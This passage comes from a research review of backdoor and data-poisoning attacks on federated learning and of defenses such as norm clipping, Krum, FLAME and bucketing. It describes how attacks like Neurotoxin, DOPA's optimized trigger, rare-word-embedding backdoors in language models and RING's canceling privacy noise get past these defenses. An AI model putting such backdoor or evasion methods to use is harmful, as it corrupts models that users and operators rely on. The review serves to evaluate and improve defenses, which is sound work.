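If the attack works because nobody corrects it, it should weaken when some honest clients hold the same inputs with the right labels. Wang and colleagues gave 50 and then 90 percent of the rare examples to honest clients. The attack weakened on all five tasks as the honest share rose, but it was still relatively strong at 50 percent.

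On Reddit, half of the examples meant that 40,000 of the 80,000 users had the same prompt about Athens with a positive ending. An operator can't easily arrange this kind of protection because it would have to know which rare inputs an attacker will choose.

In the main image test, the attack needed a mixture of rare and ordinary training data, with more than half of it rare. Too few rare examples produced a weak backdoor, and Wang and colleagues believe this is why data poisoning had failed in earlier work. Using only rare examples made the update larger and easier to reject.

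Larger models were also easier to backdoor. A wider version of the picture network took the backdoor more easily, and one with half the normal width resisted it better. The tweet model showed the same pattern, with layers of 100 or more values taking the backdoor easily. Smaller models did worse on their ordinary tasks, so an operator who used one for protection would lose accuracy. These results suggest that tests on small digit networks, such as the one by Sun and colleagues, may make clipping look better than it would with larger models.

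### Backdoors built to last

Three attacks from 2022 try to keep a backdoor in place after the attacker has left.

Neurotoxin, by Zhengming Zhang and colleagues, changes only weights that honest clients hardly change, so honest updates overwrite less of the backdoor. The attacker can find these weights by comparing successive versions of the global model that the server sends out. The method is easy to add to other attacks and roughly doubled how long their backdoors lasted.

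Neurotoxin makes a backdoor last longer but doesn't help a lone attacker plant one. *DOPA* compares aggregation rules on CIFAR-10, with the server sampling 10 of 100 clients per round for 50 rounds. With one malicious client, Neurotoxin's success rate stayed below 1 percent under every rule, even plain averaging. With ten malicious clients, it reached 64 percent under plain averaging, but only 3 percent when the server clipped at 1.0 and 2 percent with weak noise added. The short attack probably helped the defense, because longer attacks in the same study came closer to Neurotoxin's original results.

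The rare-embedding attack applies the same idea to language models, and it still worked under the tightest usable clipping and noise. In text classification, attackers could control the model's answers with less than 1 percent of clients, without reducing accuracy on clean sentences. On an easier dataset, 0.1 percent was enough. This is among the strongest evidence that clipping doesn't protect against small fractions of malicious clients, especially in phone keyboards.

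In *Thinking Two Moves Ahead* (Wen, Geiping and colleagues, 2022), the attacker uses its own data to simulate what honest clients will send next, then picks an update whose backdoor will still work after their changes. The attacker took part in only a small share of rounds, sampled at random. The attack beat tight clipping, but Krum and the median stopped it. This is probably because clipping limits only an update's length, while Krum and the median also respond to how it differs from the others. But Krum made Wang and colleagues' attack stronger, so an operator choosing between these rules has to weigh different weaknesses.

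### One malicious client among twenty

Fenaux, Wang and colleagues re-examined clipping in 2025 against the strongest attacker they could define. This attacker sees every honest update in a round before sending its own, and knows the server's rule and all its settings. The researchers argue that a defense that survives such an attacker will survive weaker ones, just as cryptographers assume that an opponent knows the algorithm.

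Against clipping, the attacker uses almost none of this information. It only sets the length of its update to τ, as the model poisoner of Shejwalkar and colleagues did, so an attacker who knew only the threshold could do the same. With one malicious client among 20, clipping lowered the backdoor's success rate on triggered CIFAR-10 pictures from 99.6 to 90.5 percent, compared with no defense, and raised the model's ordinary accuracy from 83.0 to 87.9 percent. With eight malicious clients, the success rate under clipping rose to almost 100 percent.

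Fenaux and colleagues' result seems to contradict that of Sun and colleagues, whose attacker controlled a similar share of the clients in each round, one in 30, and failed at a clipping threshold of 3. But Fenaux and colleagues used a much larger network and a picture trigger. Honest clients never train on the trigger, so they wouldn't have corrected the backdoor. Either difference could explain the different results.

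Fenaux and colleagues also claim that a single adaptive client beats clipping at any threshold that leaves the model usable. That claim is harder to check because they don't report the thresholds they tried, the number of rounds, or whether the server sampled from the 20 clients. One client is already 5 percent of the total, so the experiment fits a consortium of hospitals much better than a phone application, and it doesn't show what happens when attackers control 1 percent of clients.

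### Adding a cleaning step

Fenaux and colleagues also propose a defense based on how far a malicious update lies from the honest ones. Clipping and outlier filters work well when that distance is large. When it is small, the backdoor is only weakly embedded, and the server can remove it by training the combined model further on clean data. If the server uses both defenses, the attacker needs an update close enough to the honest ones to pass the filter but far enough away to survive the extra training, and such an update may not exist.

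To clean the model, the server trains it on 2,000 clean pictures, which is 4 percent of the training data and slightly less than one client has. It uses a schedule with very high learning rates and clips the gradients, because without clipping the training became unstable and destroyed the model.

The table shows how many of the 20 clients had to be malicious for the adaptive attack to succeed more than half the time, with the success rate and ordinary accuracy in brackets. Where eight weren't enough, it gives the figures for eight.

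| Defense | Alone | With cleaning |
|---|---|---|
| Clipping | 1 (90%, 88%) | 4 (68%, 84%) |
| Krum | 1 (97%, 79%) | held against 8 (27%, 76%) |
| Median of means | 2 (100%, 83%) | 2 (85%, 79%) |
| FLAME | 2 (56%, 82%) | held against 8 (14%, 75%) |
| Multi-Metrics | 4 (99%, 76%) | held against 8 (36%, 80%) |

Median of means splits the updates into random groups, averages each group and takes the median of the averages. FLAME filters updates by direction, clips the rest to their median length and adds noise. Multi-Metrics scores updates by several distance measures and keeps the best 30 percent.

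With cleaning, an attacker needed four clients instead of one to defeat clipping, which is a useful gain for a small consortium. The combinations with Krum, FLAME and Multi-Metrics held up better, but the model's accuracy was only 75 to 80 percent, compared with 88 percent under clipping alone, even with an attacker present. Fenaux and colleagues count a backdoor that works 36 percent of the time as a failure, but it could still do some harm.

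Clipping has the practical advantage of being compatible with secure aggregation, because clients can prove cryptographically that an update is short enough without revealing it. The cleaning step needs only the combined model. Krum and similar filters have to compare individual updates, which secure aggregation hides.

The main weakness is that the theory describes an attack only by its distance from the honest updates, while the rare-input attacks depend more on the direction of the update. A server's small clean dataset would probably contain no Southwest planes or Swedish 7s, so further training on it is unlikely to remove a backdoor for them. Fenaux and colleagues tested their combinations against four older attacks and their own adaptive ones, but not against rare inputs. Their evidence for the combined defense is good for triggers that the attacker adds to a picture, but weak for backdoors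 on natural inputs.

### One malicious client among a hundred

The setup in the 2025 study *DOPA* is closer to a phone application, because only one client in 100 is malicious and the server samples ten clients per round. The attack lasts 50 rounds, so the malicious client takes part about five times. It sees the global model whenever the server picks it, but it doesn't know which defense the server uses. The attack starts from a model that has already learned its task. The success rate is the average over the ten rounds after the attack ends.

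The attacker spends most of its effort on the trigger, a 5 × 5 pixel patch in the corner of the picture. It trains three copies of the global model, each on a different part of the attacker's data and with a different learning rate, to imitate honest clients with different data. Then it adjusts the trigger's pixels until all three copies give the wrong answer, taking larger steps when the copies agree on the direction. It labels pictures with this trigger as the target class and trains on them as usual.

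| Defense on CIFAR-10 | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 100% |
| Clipping, τ = 1.0 | 100% |
| Clipping, τ = 0.1 | 91% |
| Weak noise | 100% |
| Median | 99.9% |
| Trimmed mean | 100% |
| Krum | 43% |

Average accuracy under clipping changed by only 0.03 points during the attack. A3FL, an earlier attack with an optimized trigger, also reached 99 percent with one client at a clipping threshold of 1.0, but only 24 percent at 0.1.

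The five malicious updates can together move the model by at most 5 × τ / 10, which is 0.5 at the higher threshold and 0.05 at the lower one. A shift of 0.05 is very little for a network with millions of weights. The formula also gives 0.05 for M = 0.1 percent and τ = 1.0 over the same 50 rounds, so the experiment may be informative about attackers ten times rarer. The comparison slightly favors the attacker, because a threshold of 0.1 probably also shortens honest updates and slows their corrections.

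About half of the attack's success on CIFAR-10 can come from the trigger alone, which acts as an adversarial example that fools ordinary models of this type. In some runs Krum rejected every malicious update, and the trigger still worked 40 to 50 percent of the time. The trigger also succeeded on 50.4 percent of pictures when tested on a model trained without any malicious client. No rule for combining updates can prevent this. Krum may therefore have blocked the poisoning completely, even though the attack's success rate under Krum was 43 percent.

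Results on TinyImageNet, a harder image dataset, suggest that the poisoning matters too. The attack succeeded less than 1 percent of the time under Krum, so the trigger did little by itself, but 90 percent of the time under clipping. It succeeded 78 percent of the time under plain averaging. Since clipping should not help an attacker, the gap between clipping and plain averaging shows how much single runs can vary. All the experiments used one random seed.

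The backdoor also lasted on CIFAR-10, with a success rate near 100 percent for 2,000 rounds under some defenses and for up to 1,200 rounds under trimmed mean. If the trigger exploits a weakness that ordinary training leaves in the model, honest clients' updates would do little to remove it.

I therefore count *DOPA* as real but uncertain evidence that clipping fails at M = 1 percent. The attacker also has to be able to put the trigger on the pictures the model later receives, which is harder than relying on a trigger that people type anyway. *DOPA* lists this requirement as a limitation.

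### Hiding behind privacy noise

Noise might even help an attacker. *Your Privacy My Cloak* (2026) examines local differential privacy, where each client clips its own gradients and adds noise to them. In the other experiments, the server does the clipping.

The attack is called RING. Honest clients add random noise, and the malicious ones add noise that looks similar but cancels out when the server adds up the updates. With two malicious clients, one adds a random vector z and the other adds −z. With more, each draws its own random noise and subtracts the group's average:

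noise of client j = zⱼ − (z₁ + … + zₘ) / m

The sum over the group is exactly zero, so the backdoor reaches the model at full strength, while each single update looks noisy.

In each round of the experiments, 30 of the 120 clients took part, and two to six of those 30 (6.7 to 20 percent) were malicious. The next table gives the backdoor's success rate on handwritten digits for attackers who add the required noise, skip it, or use the canceling noise.

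| Defense and malicious clients in the round | Required noise | No noise | Canceling noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Krum, 2 of 30 | 20% | 95% | 94% |
| Multi-Krum, 6 of 30 | 77% | 100% | 100% |
| FLAME, 2 of 30 | 14% | 11% | 83% |
| FLAME, 6 of 30 | 69% | 11% | 100% |

Attackers need the canceling noise to get past FLAME, which easily detects those who skip it. Multi-Krum fails against attackers with or without the noise. With six malicious clients, it kept about 97 percent of the malicious updates and only 42 percent of the honest ones, even though it had the true number of attackers as an input.

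The noise variance may explain why Multi-Krum does so badly. If honest noise has variance σ² on each weight, it adds about 2σ² per weight to the squared distance between two honest updates. Subtracting the group average reduces the variance of the malicious noise to σ² × (m − 1) / m, where m is the number of attackers. Noise then adds only σ² × (2 − 1/m) per weight to the squared distance between a malicious and an honest update, or about 1.83σ² for six attackers. When noise dominates the updates, the malicious ones are closer to the others than the honest ones are, so Multi-Krum tends to select them.

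As expected, the effect shrank with less noise. With a looser privacy budget of 10 instead of 5, the RING attack succeeded 14 percent of the time against Multi-Krum and 11 percent against FLAME, while accuracy stayed around 90 percent. A tighter limit on each example's gradient, which also reduces the noise, had a similar effect on the digit data, but accuracy fell to between 60 and 67 percent. The study is therefore mostly evidence against combining strong client-side noise with outlier filters. It provides little evidence against weak noise that the server adds after clipping, because that noise can't hide anything from the server.

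Server-side clipping limits the length of malicious updates even when they are disguised to look normal. But strong noise makes honest updates longer, so the server would have to raise the clipping threshold τ to avoid shortening them. A malicious client could then use the extra length for its backdoor.

RING also requires at least two malicious clients in the same round. With M = 0.1 percent and 50 clients sampled per round, that happens in about one round in 850. With 5,000 clients per round, the average round would include five malicious clients.

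In *XFED*, each malicious client builds its poisoned update without exchanging anything with the others. This makes an attack using scattered phones more plausible, because the attacker doesn't have to keep them in contact. Clipping still imposes the same limit, which depends on the number of malicious clients and not on whether they cooperate.

### How many attackers each result needed

None of these experiments reproduces a population of millions of clients. Even at M = 1 percent, malicious clients that control their own updates are 100 times as common as Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic. Still, the results at 1 percent or less are much more relevant to phones than the results at 5 percent or more. In the table, the share is the average share of malicious updates for Wang and colleagues, and the share of malicious clients in the other rows.

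| Experiment | Malicious share | Clients per round | Result with clipping | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, pictures | 1% | 10 of 200 | Backdoor got through at τ = 2 | 1% or less, sampled |
| Wang and colleagues, digits | 0.33% | 30 of 3,383 | Backdoor got through at τ = 2 | 1% or less, sampled |
| Wang and colleagues, tweets | 1% | 10 of 1,948 | Backdoor got through at τ = 1.5 | 1% or less, sampled |
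| Rare word embeddings | under 1% | a sample | Almost as successful as without a defense | 1% or less, sampled |
| *DOPA*, CIFAR-10 | 1% | 10 of 100 | 100% success at τ = 1.0, 91% at 0.1 | 1% or less, sampled |
| Neurotoxin, as tested in *DOPA* | 10% | 10 of 100 | 3% success at τ = 1.0 | 5% or more, clipping held |
| Fenaux and colleagues | 5% | not given, 20 in total | 90% success, threshold not given | Break at 5%, nothing lower tested |
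| *Your Privacy My Cloak*, digits | 6.7–20% | 30 of 120 | 83–100% success against FLAME, which includes clipping | Break at 6.7%, nothing lower tested |

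## What changes when clients' data differ strongly

The backdoors that got past clipping mostly used inputs that few honest clients had. When clients' data differ strongly, many more inputs are rare in this way, because each client has data for only a small part of the task. Honest updates also differ more from one another, which is a problem for any defense that treats unusual updates as suspicious.

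### Seven honest clients

In a simple example, seven honest clients train a model with two weights for one round. Five write in English and each send the update (1, 0). The other two write in Welsh and each send (0, 5), which is longer because the model has had little training on Welsh and has more to learn. The average, (0.71, 1.43), is the update the model should get.

| Rule | Result | How much of the Welsh update survives |
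|---|---|---|
| Plain average | (0.71, 1.43) | All |
| Clipping, τ = 5 | (0.71, 1.43) | All |
| Clipping, τ = 1 | (0.71, 0.29) | A fifth |
| Coordinate-wise median | (1, 0) | None |
| Trimmed mean, m = 2 | (1, 0) | None |
| Krum, m = 2 | (1, 0) | None |

Only two of the seven values for the second weight differ from zero, so the median is zero. The trimmed mean drops the same two values as if attackers had sent them. Krum picks an English update because the English updates are identical to one another. If this happens in every round, the model never learns Welsh.

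Clipping never removes the Welsh updates completely, but how much remains depends on the threshold τ. An attacker who controls one of the seven clients can move the model by τ/7, which is 0.71 at a threshold of 5 and 0.14 at a threshold of 1. Using the higher threshold to avoid clipping the Welsh updates therefore lets the attacker move the model five times as far. A server that sets τ to the median update length would choose 1 here and shrink the Welsh updates.

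The limit on an attacker's total push grows in the same way. In the worked example with M = 0.1 percent, it would rise from 1.5 to 7.5 if clients' data differed so much that the server had to raise τ from 3 to 15.

Heterogeneity weakens clipping in two other ways. First, honest updates that point in different directions partly cancel out, while the attacker's update keeps its full length. If 49 honest clients send updates of length 1 in the same direction, their sum has length 49. If the directions are random, the sum has length about 7, so one clipped malicious update of length 1 grows from 2 to 14 percent of the length of the honest sum. Second, honest clients undo less of a backdoor when few of them hold correct examples of the inputs it targets.

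### Honest clients who look like attackers

*Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) shows that robust rules can fail without any attacker. ("Byzantine" participants are ones who may send anything.) In its simplest example, an odd number of clients are split as evenly as possible between the values 1 and −1. The average is about 0, but Krum, the median and the geometric median all return 1 or −1. No client is representative of the whole group, so a rule that looks for a representative client can't succeed.

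They then trained a small network on handwritten digits with 20 honest clients. They made each digit rarer than the one before it and divided the pictures among the clients by digit. In a second experiment, the digits were equally common and 5 of 25 clients were malicious. These clients used what Karimireddy and colleagues call a mimic attack, in which they all copy one honest client's update, so that update counts six times. Filters can't distinguish the copies from the honest update because they are identical.

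| Rule | No attackers, same data mixture | No attackers, data differ | Mimic attack, data differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 98.8% | 98.8% | 92.7% |
| Centered clipping | 98.8% | 98.8% | 91.5% |
| Geometric median | 98.6% | 82.6% | 78.9% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 97.7% | 80.4% | 64.3% |
| Krum | 98.0% | 89.9% | 37.3% |

Without attackers, Krum, the median and the geometric median learned only the two or three most common digits when the clients' data differed, while centered clipping kept its full accuracy. A model that recognizes only three digits can reach 80 percent accuracy only if the test pictures are as unbalanced as the training pictures, so these figures probably understate the harm to people who write the rare digits.

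Plain averaging did best under the mimic attack. But the experiment made 20 percent of the clients malicious and let them see an honest client's update before sending their own, conditions far from those of a phone application. If only M = 0.1 percent of clients were malicious, a few extra copies of one honest update would hardly matter.

In centered clipping, the server guesses the average update, then limits how far each update may lie from this guess. If the guess is zero, this is ordinary norm clipping. The right limit depends on how much honest updates differ, and Karimireddy and colleagues describe setting it automatically as an open question. In their experiments, one fixed formula worked well against every attack.

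The production-scale study by Shejwalkar and colleagues is a milder test of the same loss of accuracy. With no attackers on CIFAR-10, clipping did not reduce accuracy, but the median lowered it from 86.6 to 84.2 percent, the geometric median to 84.6 percent, Krum to 46.9 percent, and a majority vote on the sign of each value to 35.1 percent. Trimmed mean matched plain averaging, presumably because m was zero and the rule trimmed nothing.

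The median loses 2.4 points even without an attack, while realistic attacks under clipping caused a loss of less than 1 point in most of the study's tests. An operator who switched from clipping to the median would therefore usually lose more from the new defense than from the attacks.

### The error no server can avoid

No defense can fully solve this problem, because a server can't tell an honest client with unusual data from an attacker who imitates one. For example, suppose ten clients train a model with a single weight. Nine clients' data fit best when the weight is 0, and the tenth client's data fit best when it is 10. The best overall weight is 1 if the tenth client is honest and 0 if it is malicious. The server receives the same updates in both cases, so it must choose the same weight, which will be wrong by at least 0.5 in one of them.

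Karimireddy and colleagues turned this argument into a theorem. Let h² be the average squared distance between one honest client's gradient and the average honest gradient, which is the measure of heterogeneity in the earlier bound by Allouah and colleagues. For any training method, there are cases in which

squared length of the final gradient ≥ constant × M × h²

In the ten-client example, if each client's loss is half the squared distance from its best weight, h² is 9 when everyone is honest. M × h² is then 0.9, and the unavoidable squared error is 0.5² = 0.25, a little over a quarter of M × h². More training doesn't reduce this error, because the server never gets the information needed to do so.

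They also proved that a good rule comes close to this limit. After T rounds, the average squared gradient is at most of the order of

c × M × h² + terms that shrink towards zero as T grows

where c measures the quality of the rule. The proof assumes that every client takes part in every round, as hospitals would. Each client also has to send momentum, a running average of its recent gradients, which a phone that takes part once can't usefully build up.

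The factor M is reassuring for phones, because the unavoidable error is 200 times smaller at M = 0.1 percent than at 20 percent if the clients' data differ equally in both cases. Client sampling weakens this guarantee, since the rule must withstand the worst round, but the harm is still greatest when clients' data differ strongly and attackers are numerous.

A large enough model can escape the limit altogether. If it can fit every honest client's data at once, the clients' gradients all approach zero as training succeeds, and a persistent attacker stands out more and more. Karimireddy and colleagues showed that the error then vanishes, provided that

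B² < 1 / (60 × c × M)

where B² is the largest ratio between the clients' disagreement and the squared length of the average gradient. With c = 1, the limit on B² is about 17 at M = 0.1 percent but only 0.17 at 10 percent.

This result is about overall accuracy, and Karimireddy and colleagues do not address backdoors. Larger models may be more vulnerable to those. Wang and colleagues found that wider networks were easier to backdoor, presumably because the spare capacity that lets a model fit unusual data from honest clients also lets it fit the attacker's examples.

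### Averaging in small groups first

Karimireddy and colleagues proposed a fix called bucketing. The server shuffles the updates, averages them in groups of s, and then applies a robust rule to the averages. In the example with values of 1 and −1, about half of random pairs contain one of each and average to 0, so the median of the pair averages is usually 0.

Bucketing averages updates in groups of s, which divides the expected squared difference between honest inputs to the aggregation rule by s. But one malicious update contaminates its whole group, so the malicious share of the inputs can also grow by a factor of s. The recommended group size is the largest malicious share the rule can tolerate, divided by the share the server expects. For the median, with two attackers among a round's 50 clients, this is 0.5 / 0.04 = 12.5, rounded down to 12. The server would then have five group averages,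 of which at most two are contaminated.

Even groups of two raised accuracy substantially in the digit experiments. Without attackers, the median rose from 80.4 to 95.6 percent and the geometric median from 82.6 to 97.3 percent. Under the mimic attack, the median rose from 64.3 to 78.6 percent and Krum from 37.3 to 53.2 percent. Plain averaging still scored 92.7 percent against that attack, slightly ahead of every robust rule.

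*Fixing by Mixing* (2023) points out that bucketing reduces heterogeneity only on average. A shuffle can put similar clients together by chance, and attackers can do the most damage in such a round. The paper instead proposes nearest-neighbor mixing, which replaces every update with the average of the updates closest to it. In the paper's experiments, this consistently came closer than bucketing to the true average of the honest updates. However, the server has to compare every update with every other, which takes a lot of computation when a round has many clients.

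Neither method works with ordinary secure aggregation, so an operator who wants to hide individual updates has more reason to stay with clipping.

### When the plain average beats robust rules

Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks*, proved that plain averaging can be the best choice if the attacker only changes labels. In the attack they study, malicious clients mislabel some or all of their examples but otherwise train as intended.

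The reason takes one line of algebra. If a fraction M of the clients is malicious, then

average of all updates − average of honest updates = M × (average of malicious updates − average of honest updates)

Let P be the largest distance between a malicious client's gradient and the average honest gradient. Plain averaging is then off by at most M × P. Wrong labels can't make P arbitrarily large, because the size of a simple classifier's inputs limits its gradient, whatever the labels.

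A robust rule's error comes instead from discarding some honest updates or giving them less weight, so it depends on H, the largest distance between an honest client's gradient and the honest average. For any such rule, the error can reach at least H × M / (1 − 2M) when M is below a third. If the honest clients have similar data, H is small and the robust rule has the smaller error. If they differ as much from one another as the poisoned client differs from them, P and H are about equal, and plain averaging has the smaller error.

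Peng and colleagues compared how the remaining squared error grows in this second case:

| Rule | Order of the remaining error | At M = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | M² × H² | 0.010 × H² |
| Trimmed mean | M² × H² / (1 − 2M)² | 0.016 × H² |
| FABA | M² × H² / (1 − 3M)² | 0.020 × H² |
| Centered clipping | M × H² | 0.100 × H² |
| Best possible | M² × H² | 0.010 × H² |

FABA repeatedly drops the update farthest from the average. The table leaves out constants and, for trimmed mean, a further factor in the proof that can grow with the number of honest clients. The entries for the defenses are upper limits, so a rule might do better than its entry. At M = 0.1 percent, the formulas for trimmed mean and FABA are within 1 percent of the one for plain averaging, so plain averaging has almost no advantage.

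(The best possible error here contains M², while Karimireddy and colleagues' limit contains M. The two don't conflict, because H² uses the most unusual honest client and h² uses the average one. In the ten-client example, H² is 81 and h² is 9, so M² × H² is 0.81 and M × h² is 0.9.)

Their experiments used ten clients, one of them poisoned, and the results depended strongly on how the data were divided. When every client had the same mixture of digits, plain averaging was clearly the worst rule for the simplest model. When each client held a single class, plain averaging was the best rule in every test, although all rules lost accuracy. Some of that loss was unavoidable, because no other client had correctly labeled examples of the poisoned client's class.

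Between these extremes, Peng and colleagues varied α on handwritten digits from 5 down to 0.01. Plain averaging was the best rule at every attack strength only when α was 0.01. At 0.03, it was best unless the attacker flipped every label. Both values are far below those in most federated learning experiments. At more usual settings, the result suggests that robust rules may help little, but it doesn't prove that they do harm.

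The theorem doesn't cover model poisoners, who can send whatever they like, or data poisoners who also alter the inputs, for example by adding a trigger. It concerns overall accuracy, so it doesn't rule out a backdoor. It also assumes that every client takes part in every round and sends the result of a single training step.

Clipping would extend part of the argument to model poisoners. If the server clips every update to length τ, no malicious update can be more than 2τ from the average of the clipped honest ones. The algebra above then limits the error in one round to 2 × M × τ, whatever the attacker sends. This limit excludes the error from shortening honest updates, so τ still has to suit the honest clients.

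*Topology-Independent Robustness of the Weighted Mean under Label Poisoning Attacks* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) extended the result to networks without a server, in which each client combines its model with those of its neighbors. If a client has few neighbors, a large share of them may be poisoned even when attackers are rare overall. The robust rules got worse in such networks, but plain averaging didn't. With a server, sampling can also make the malicious share in a round much higher than the overall share. At M = 0.1 percent, a round of 50 that includes one malicious client is 2 percent malicious.

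### Who loses accuracy

Average accuracy can hide which clients a defense harms. Wang and colleagues examined this with the rare airplane pictures from their backdoor attack. They divided the Southwest Airlines photos between the attacker, who labeled them as trucks, and ten honest clients, who labeled them correctly. Krum never selected an update from any of these clients. Multi-Krum sometimes accepted updates from the honest ones, but only when several of them took part in the same round, so that their updates resembled one another. With ten such clients among 200 and ten sampled per round, several would take part together in about 8 percent of rounds.

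In another test, Wang and colleagues divided CIFAR-10 evenly among 90 clients, all of whom took part in every round. One honest client also had 588 correctly labeled photos of WOW Airlines planes, which made up about half of its data. They measured fairness as the lowest accuracy on any client's data divided by the highest, so a value of 1 means the model is equally accurate on every client's data.

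Krum rejected both the attacker and the client with the WOW photos because they were unlike the other clients. This kept the backdoor out, but the model then did badly on the WOW photos and had a poor fairness ratio. Without a defense, the model learned the WOW photos and was fairer, but it also learned the backdoor.

Weak noise caused a related problem. As Wang and colleagues increased the noise, accuracy fell on all pictures, but most on those of Southwest planes. This is probably because many clients restore common knowledge faster than a few clients can restore rare knowledge, which is also why noise works against backdoors.

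These fairness tests covered Krum, Multi-Krum and weak noise but not clipping. The seven-client example suggests that clipping would be gentler on unusual clients, because it leaves them some influence. How much it hurts them depends on whether they send longer updates than others, which an operator can check only if it can see update lengths for different groups of users.

### How different the simulated clients are

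Most experiments create heterogeneity with the Dirichlet parameter α, whose values are hard to interpret. One way to interpret them is to calculate the probability that two random examples from the same client belong to the same class. With ten classes, this probability is (α + 1) / (10α + 1). It would be 10 percent if every client had an even mixture of classes.

| α | Chance that two examples share a class | Where it appears |
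|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | Shejwalkar and colleagues, CIFAR-10 |
| 0.5 | 25% | Wang and colleagues, pictures and digits |
| 0.1 | 55% | Common choice for a severe test |
| 0.03 | 79% | Plain average starts to win in Peng and colleagues' tests |
| 0.01 | 92% | Most extreme setting in the same tests |

Researchers label these values differently. *Robust Knowledge Distillation in Federated Learning* (2025) calls 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 extreme and 0.7 and 0.9 moderate, while Peng and colleagues call 1 mild. By the measure in the table, 0.5 is much closer to 1 than to 0.1. The CIFAR-10 results in favor of clipping and Wang and colleagues' results against it therefore both come from clients whose data don't differ very much.

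A Dirichlet split also captures only one kind of difference, because it changes how many cats and trucks each client has but draws every client's cats from the same collection. A split by writer or user also includes differences in handwriting, vocabulary, and how much data people produce. In the digit experiment by Sun and colleagues, each client was a real writer. Wang and colleagues used the same number of clients but distributed the digits with α = 0.5, so the number of 7s probably varied more among their honest clients. This may have helped their attacker a little, but the unfamiliar Swedish 7s are the more likely reason the attack succeeded.

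Wang and colleagues used real users as the clients for their Reddit data, but they divided their tweets among clients at random, which makes the clients nearly alike. Their backdoor still got past clipping on the tweets. Clipping can therefore fail even when clients' data don't differ strongly, as long as the attacker's inputs are rare among all clients.

Recent experiments that vary α also show that it matters, but they don't represent phones well. *BackDFL* (2026), a benchmark for networks without a server, varied α from 0.3 to 1.0 on pictures of traffic signs. Clipping and weak noise protected markedly less well as clients differed more, while the backdoor's highest success rate against FLAME stayed between 3 and 6 percent. Fifteen percent of the clients were malicious, 150 times the share that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic for data poisoning.

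*MARS* (2025) reports much worse results for FLAME than *BackDFL* does. Against the 3DFed attack, FLAME scored 86 percent on the paper's combined measure of defense when clients had nearly the same data (α = 10), but only about 30 percent when their data differed. The choice of attack probably explains much of the disagreement, since *BackDFL* used A3FL. FLAME's filter is a more likely weak point than its clipping, because the filter looks for updates with unusual directions, and the directions of honest updates spread out as clients' data become more different.

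Single runs are also less reliable when clients' data differ strongly. *Adaptive Federated Learning Defences via Trust-Aware Deep Q-Networks* (2025) tests a learned defense on CIFAR-10 and reports a standard deviation in the backdoor's success rate of 17 points at α = 0.1 and between 3 and 8 points at α = 0.4 or above. At α = 0.1, a difference of 10 or 15 points between two defenses could easily be due to chance unless the researchers repeat the experiment several times.

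## What shared benchmarks find

Sun et al. and Fenaux et al. got opposite results on clipping with similar shares of attackers, but their experiments differed in too many other ways to tell why. A shared benchmark avoids this problem by running many attacks and defenses in the same code, with the same clients, data and measurements.

### Why single papers are hard to compare

Dao and colleagues found three schedules for malicious clients in the published backdoor attacks they collected for BackFed. Some researchers have these clients attack in a single round with scaled updates, some include one of them about every tenth round, and others include all of them in every round for a while. A server that samples clients at random doesn't reliably produce any of these schedules. In an example from *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026),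 the server samples ten of 100 clients per round. To have a 99 percent chance of getting at least four malicious clients into a given round, an attacker must control about 70 of the 100.

A result can reverse depending on which rounds the attackers join. In a distributed-trigger attack, each malicious client plants one fragment of the trigger, and the attacker later shows the model the whole trigger. The original experiments put the attackers in the same rounds, and the attack did better than one with an ordinary trigger. Dao and colleagues sampled the attackers at random and kept the total number of trigger pixels the same. Under plain averaging on CIFAR-10, the distributed trigger then worked 38 percent of the time and the ordinary one 58 percent. When they restored the original participation schedule, the distributed attack became stronger and lasted longer.

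Published experiments also differ in how they split the data, with α ranging from 0.2 to 0.9, and in whether malicious clients all hold the same data. Dao and colleagues found that whether attackers hold the same data matters a lot for Neurotoxin. Attackers with different data pick different weights to hide the backdoor in, and honest clients change some of those weights, so the backdoor fades sooner.

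Some differences come from coding errors. Dao and colleagues list several in the code of published attacks:

- Most attacks add the trigger after the program has normalized the picture (rescaled its pixel values). A real attacker can only change the picture before that step.
- The code for A3FL, an attack with an optimized trigger, allowed pixel values between −2 and 2, although Dao and colleagues say that only values between 0 and 1 are possible. The attack became much weaker when they corrected this.
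- The code for the 3DFed attack miscalculated distances in its copy of DeepSight, a defense that groups similar updates, which made DeepSight much worse at finding malicious ones.
- Neurotoxin's authors used the same poisoned data for training and testing, so its success rate may partly measure memorization.

The last three errors all favor the attacker. BackFed may also contain errors, as Dao and colleagues acknowledge, because it reimplements 14 attacks and 17 defenses.

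Papers that propose defenses tend to err in the other direction. *Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 50 of them. About 30 percent tested only on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits on which even undefended models resist poisoning well, and 40 percent used simple attacks such as label flipping. Chen and colleagues cite an example from an earlier paper by the same group, in which FedRecover, a method for repairing a model after an attack, did well on digits and pictures of clothing but faltered on CIFAR-10.

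Khan and colleagues also criticize tests that use an algorithm in which each client takes one step per round, because training then needs more rounds and the attacker gets more chances. But their own tests give the attacker 20 percent of the clients and, in most cases, let it see every honest update. They chose 20 percent to stay comparable with earlier studies, although one of them, Shejwalkar, had co-written the 2021 paper that called such shares unrealistic. Other researchers who want comparable results have the same reason to use high shares.

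### How BackFed tests a defense

In BackFed, the attacker controls 10 percent of clients, and the server samples clients at random each round. The CIFAR-10 test has 100 clients with a simulated data split (α = 0.5), and 10 take part in each round. The FEMNIST test has 3,550 clients, each corresponding to a real writer, and 30 take part in each round. An average round therefore includes one malicious client on CIFAR-10 and three on FEMNIST, though about a third of CIFAR-10 rounds include none.

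On CIFAR-10, the model first trains for 2,000 rounds without attackers, reaching 74 percent accuracy, and then for another 300 with the defense switched on. The attack then lasts 300 rounds, and training continues for 300 more to show how long the backdoor survives. Starting the attack this late probably helps the attacker, because honest updates are small by then.

Each malicious client poisons 20 of the 64 examples in every training batch. It controls its own training completely but doesn't know which rule the server uses. For defenses with an adjustable server learning rate η, Dao and colleagues set η to 0.1.

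### One scaled attack or many small ones

The table gives the success rate of a backdoor triggered by a small, fixed patch of pixels. Unlike the repeated attack, the single-round attack scales up its updates, as in model replacement. The last column gives ordinary accuracy on FEMNIST after training with each rule from the start, without an attacker.

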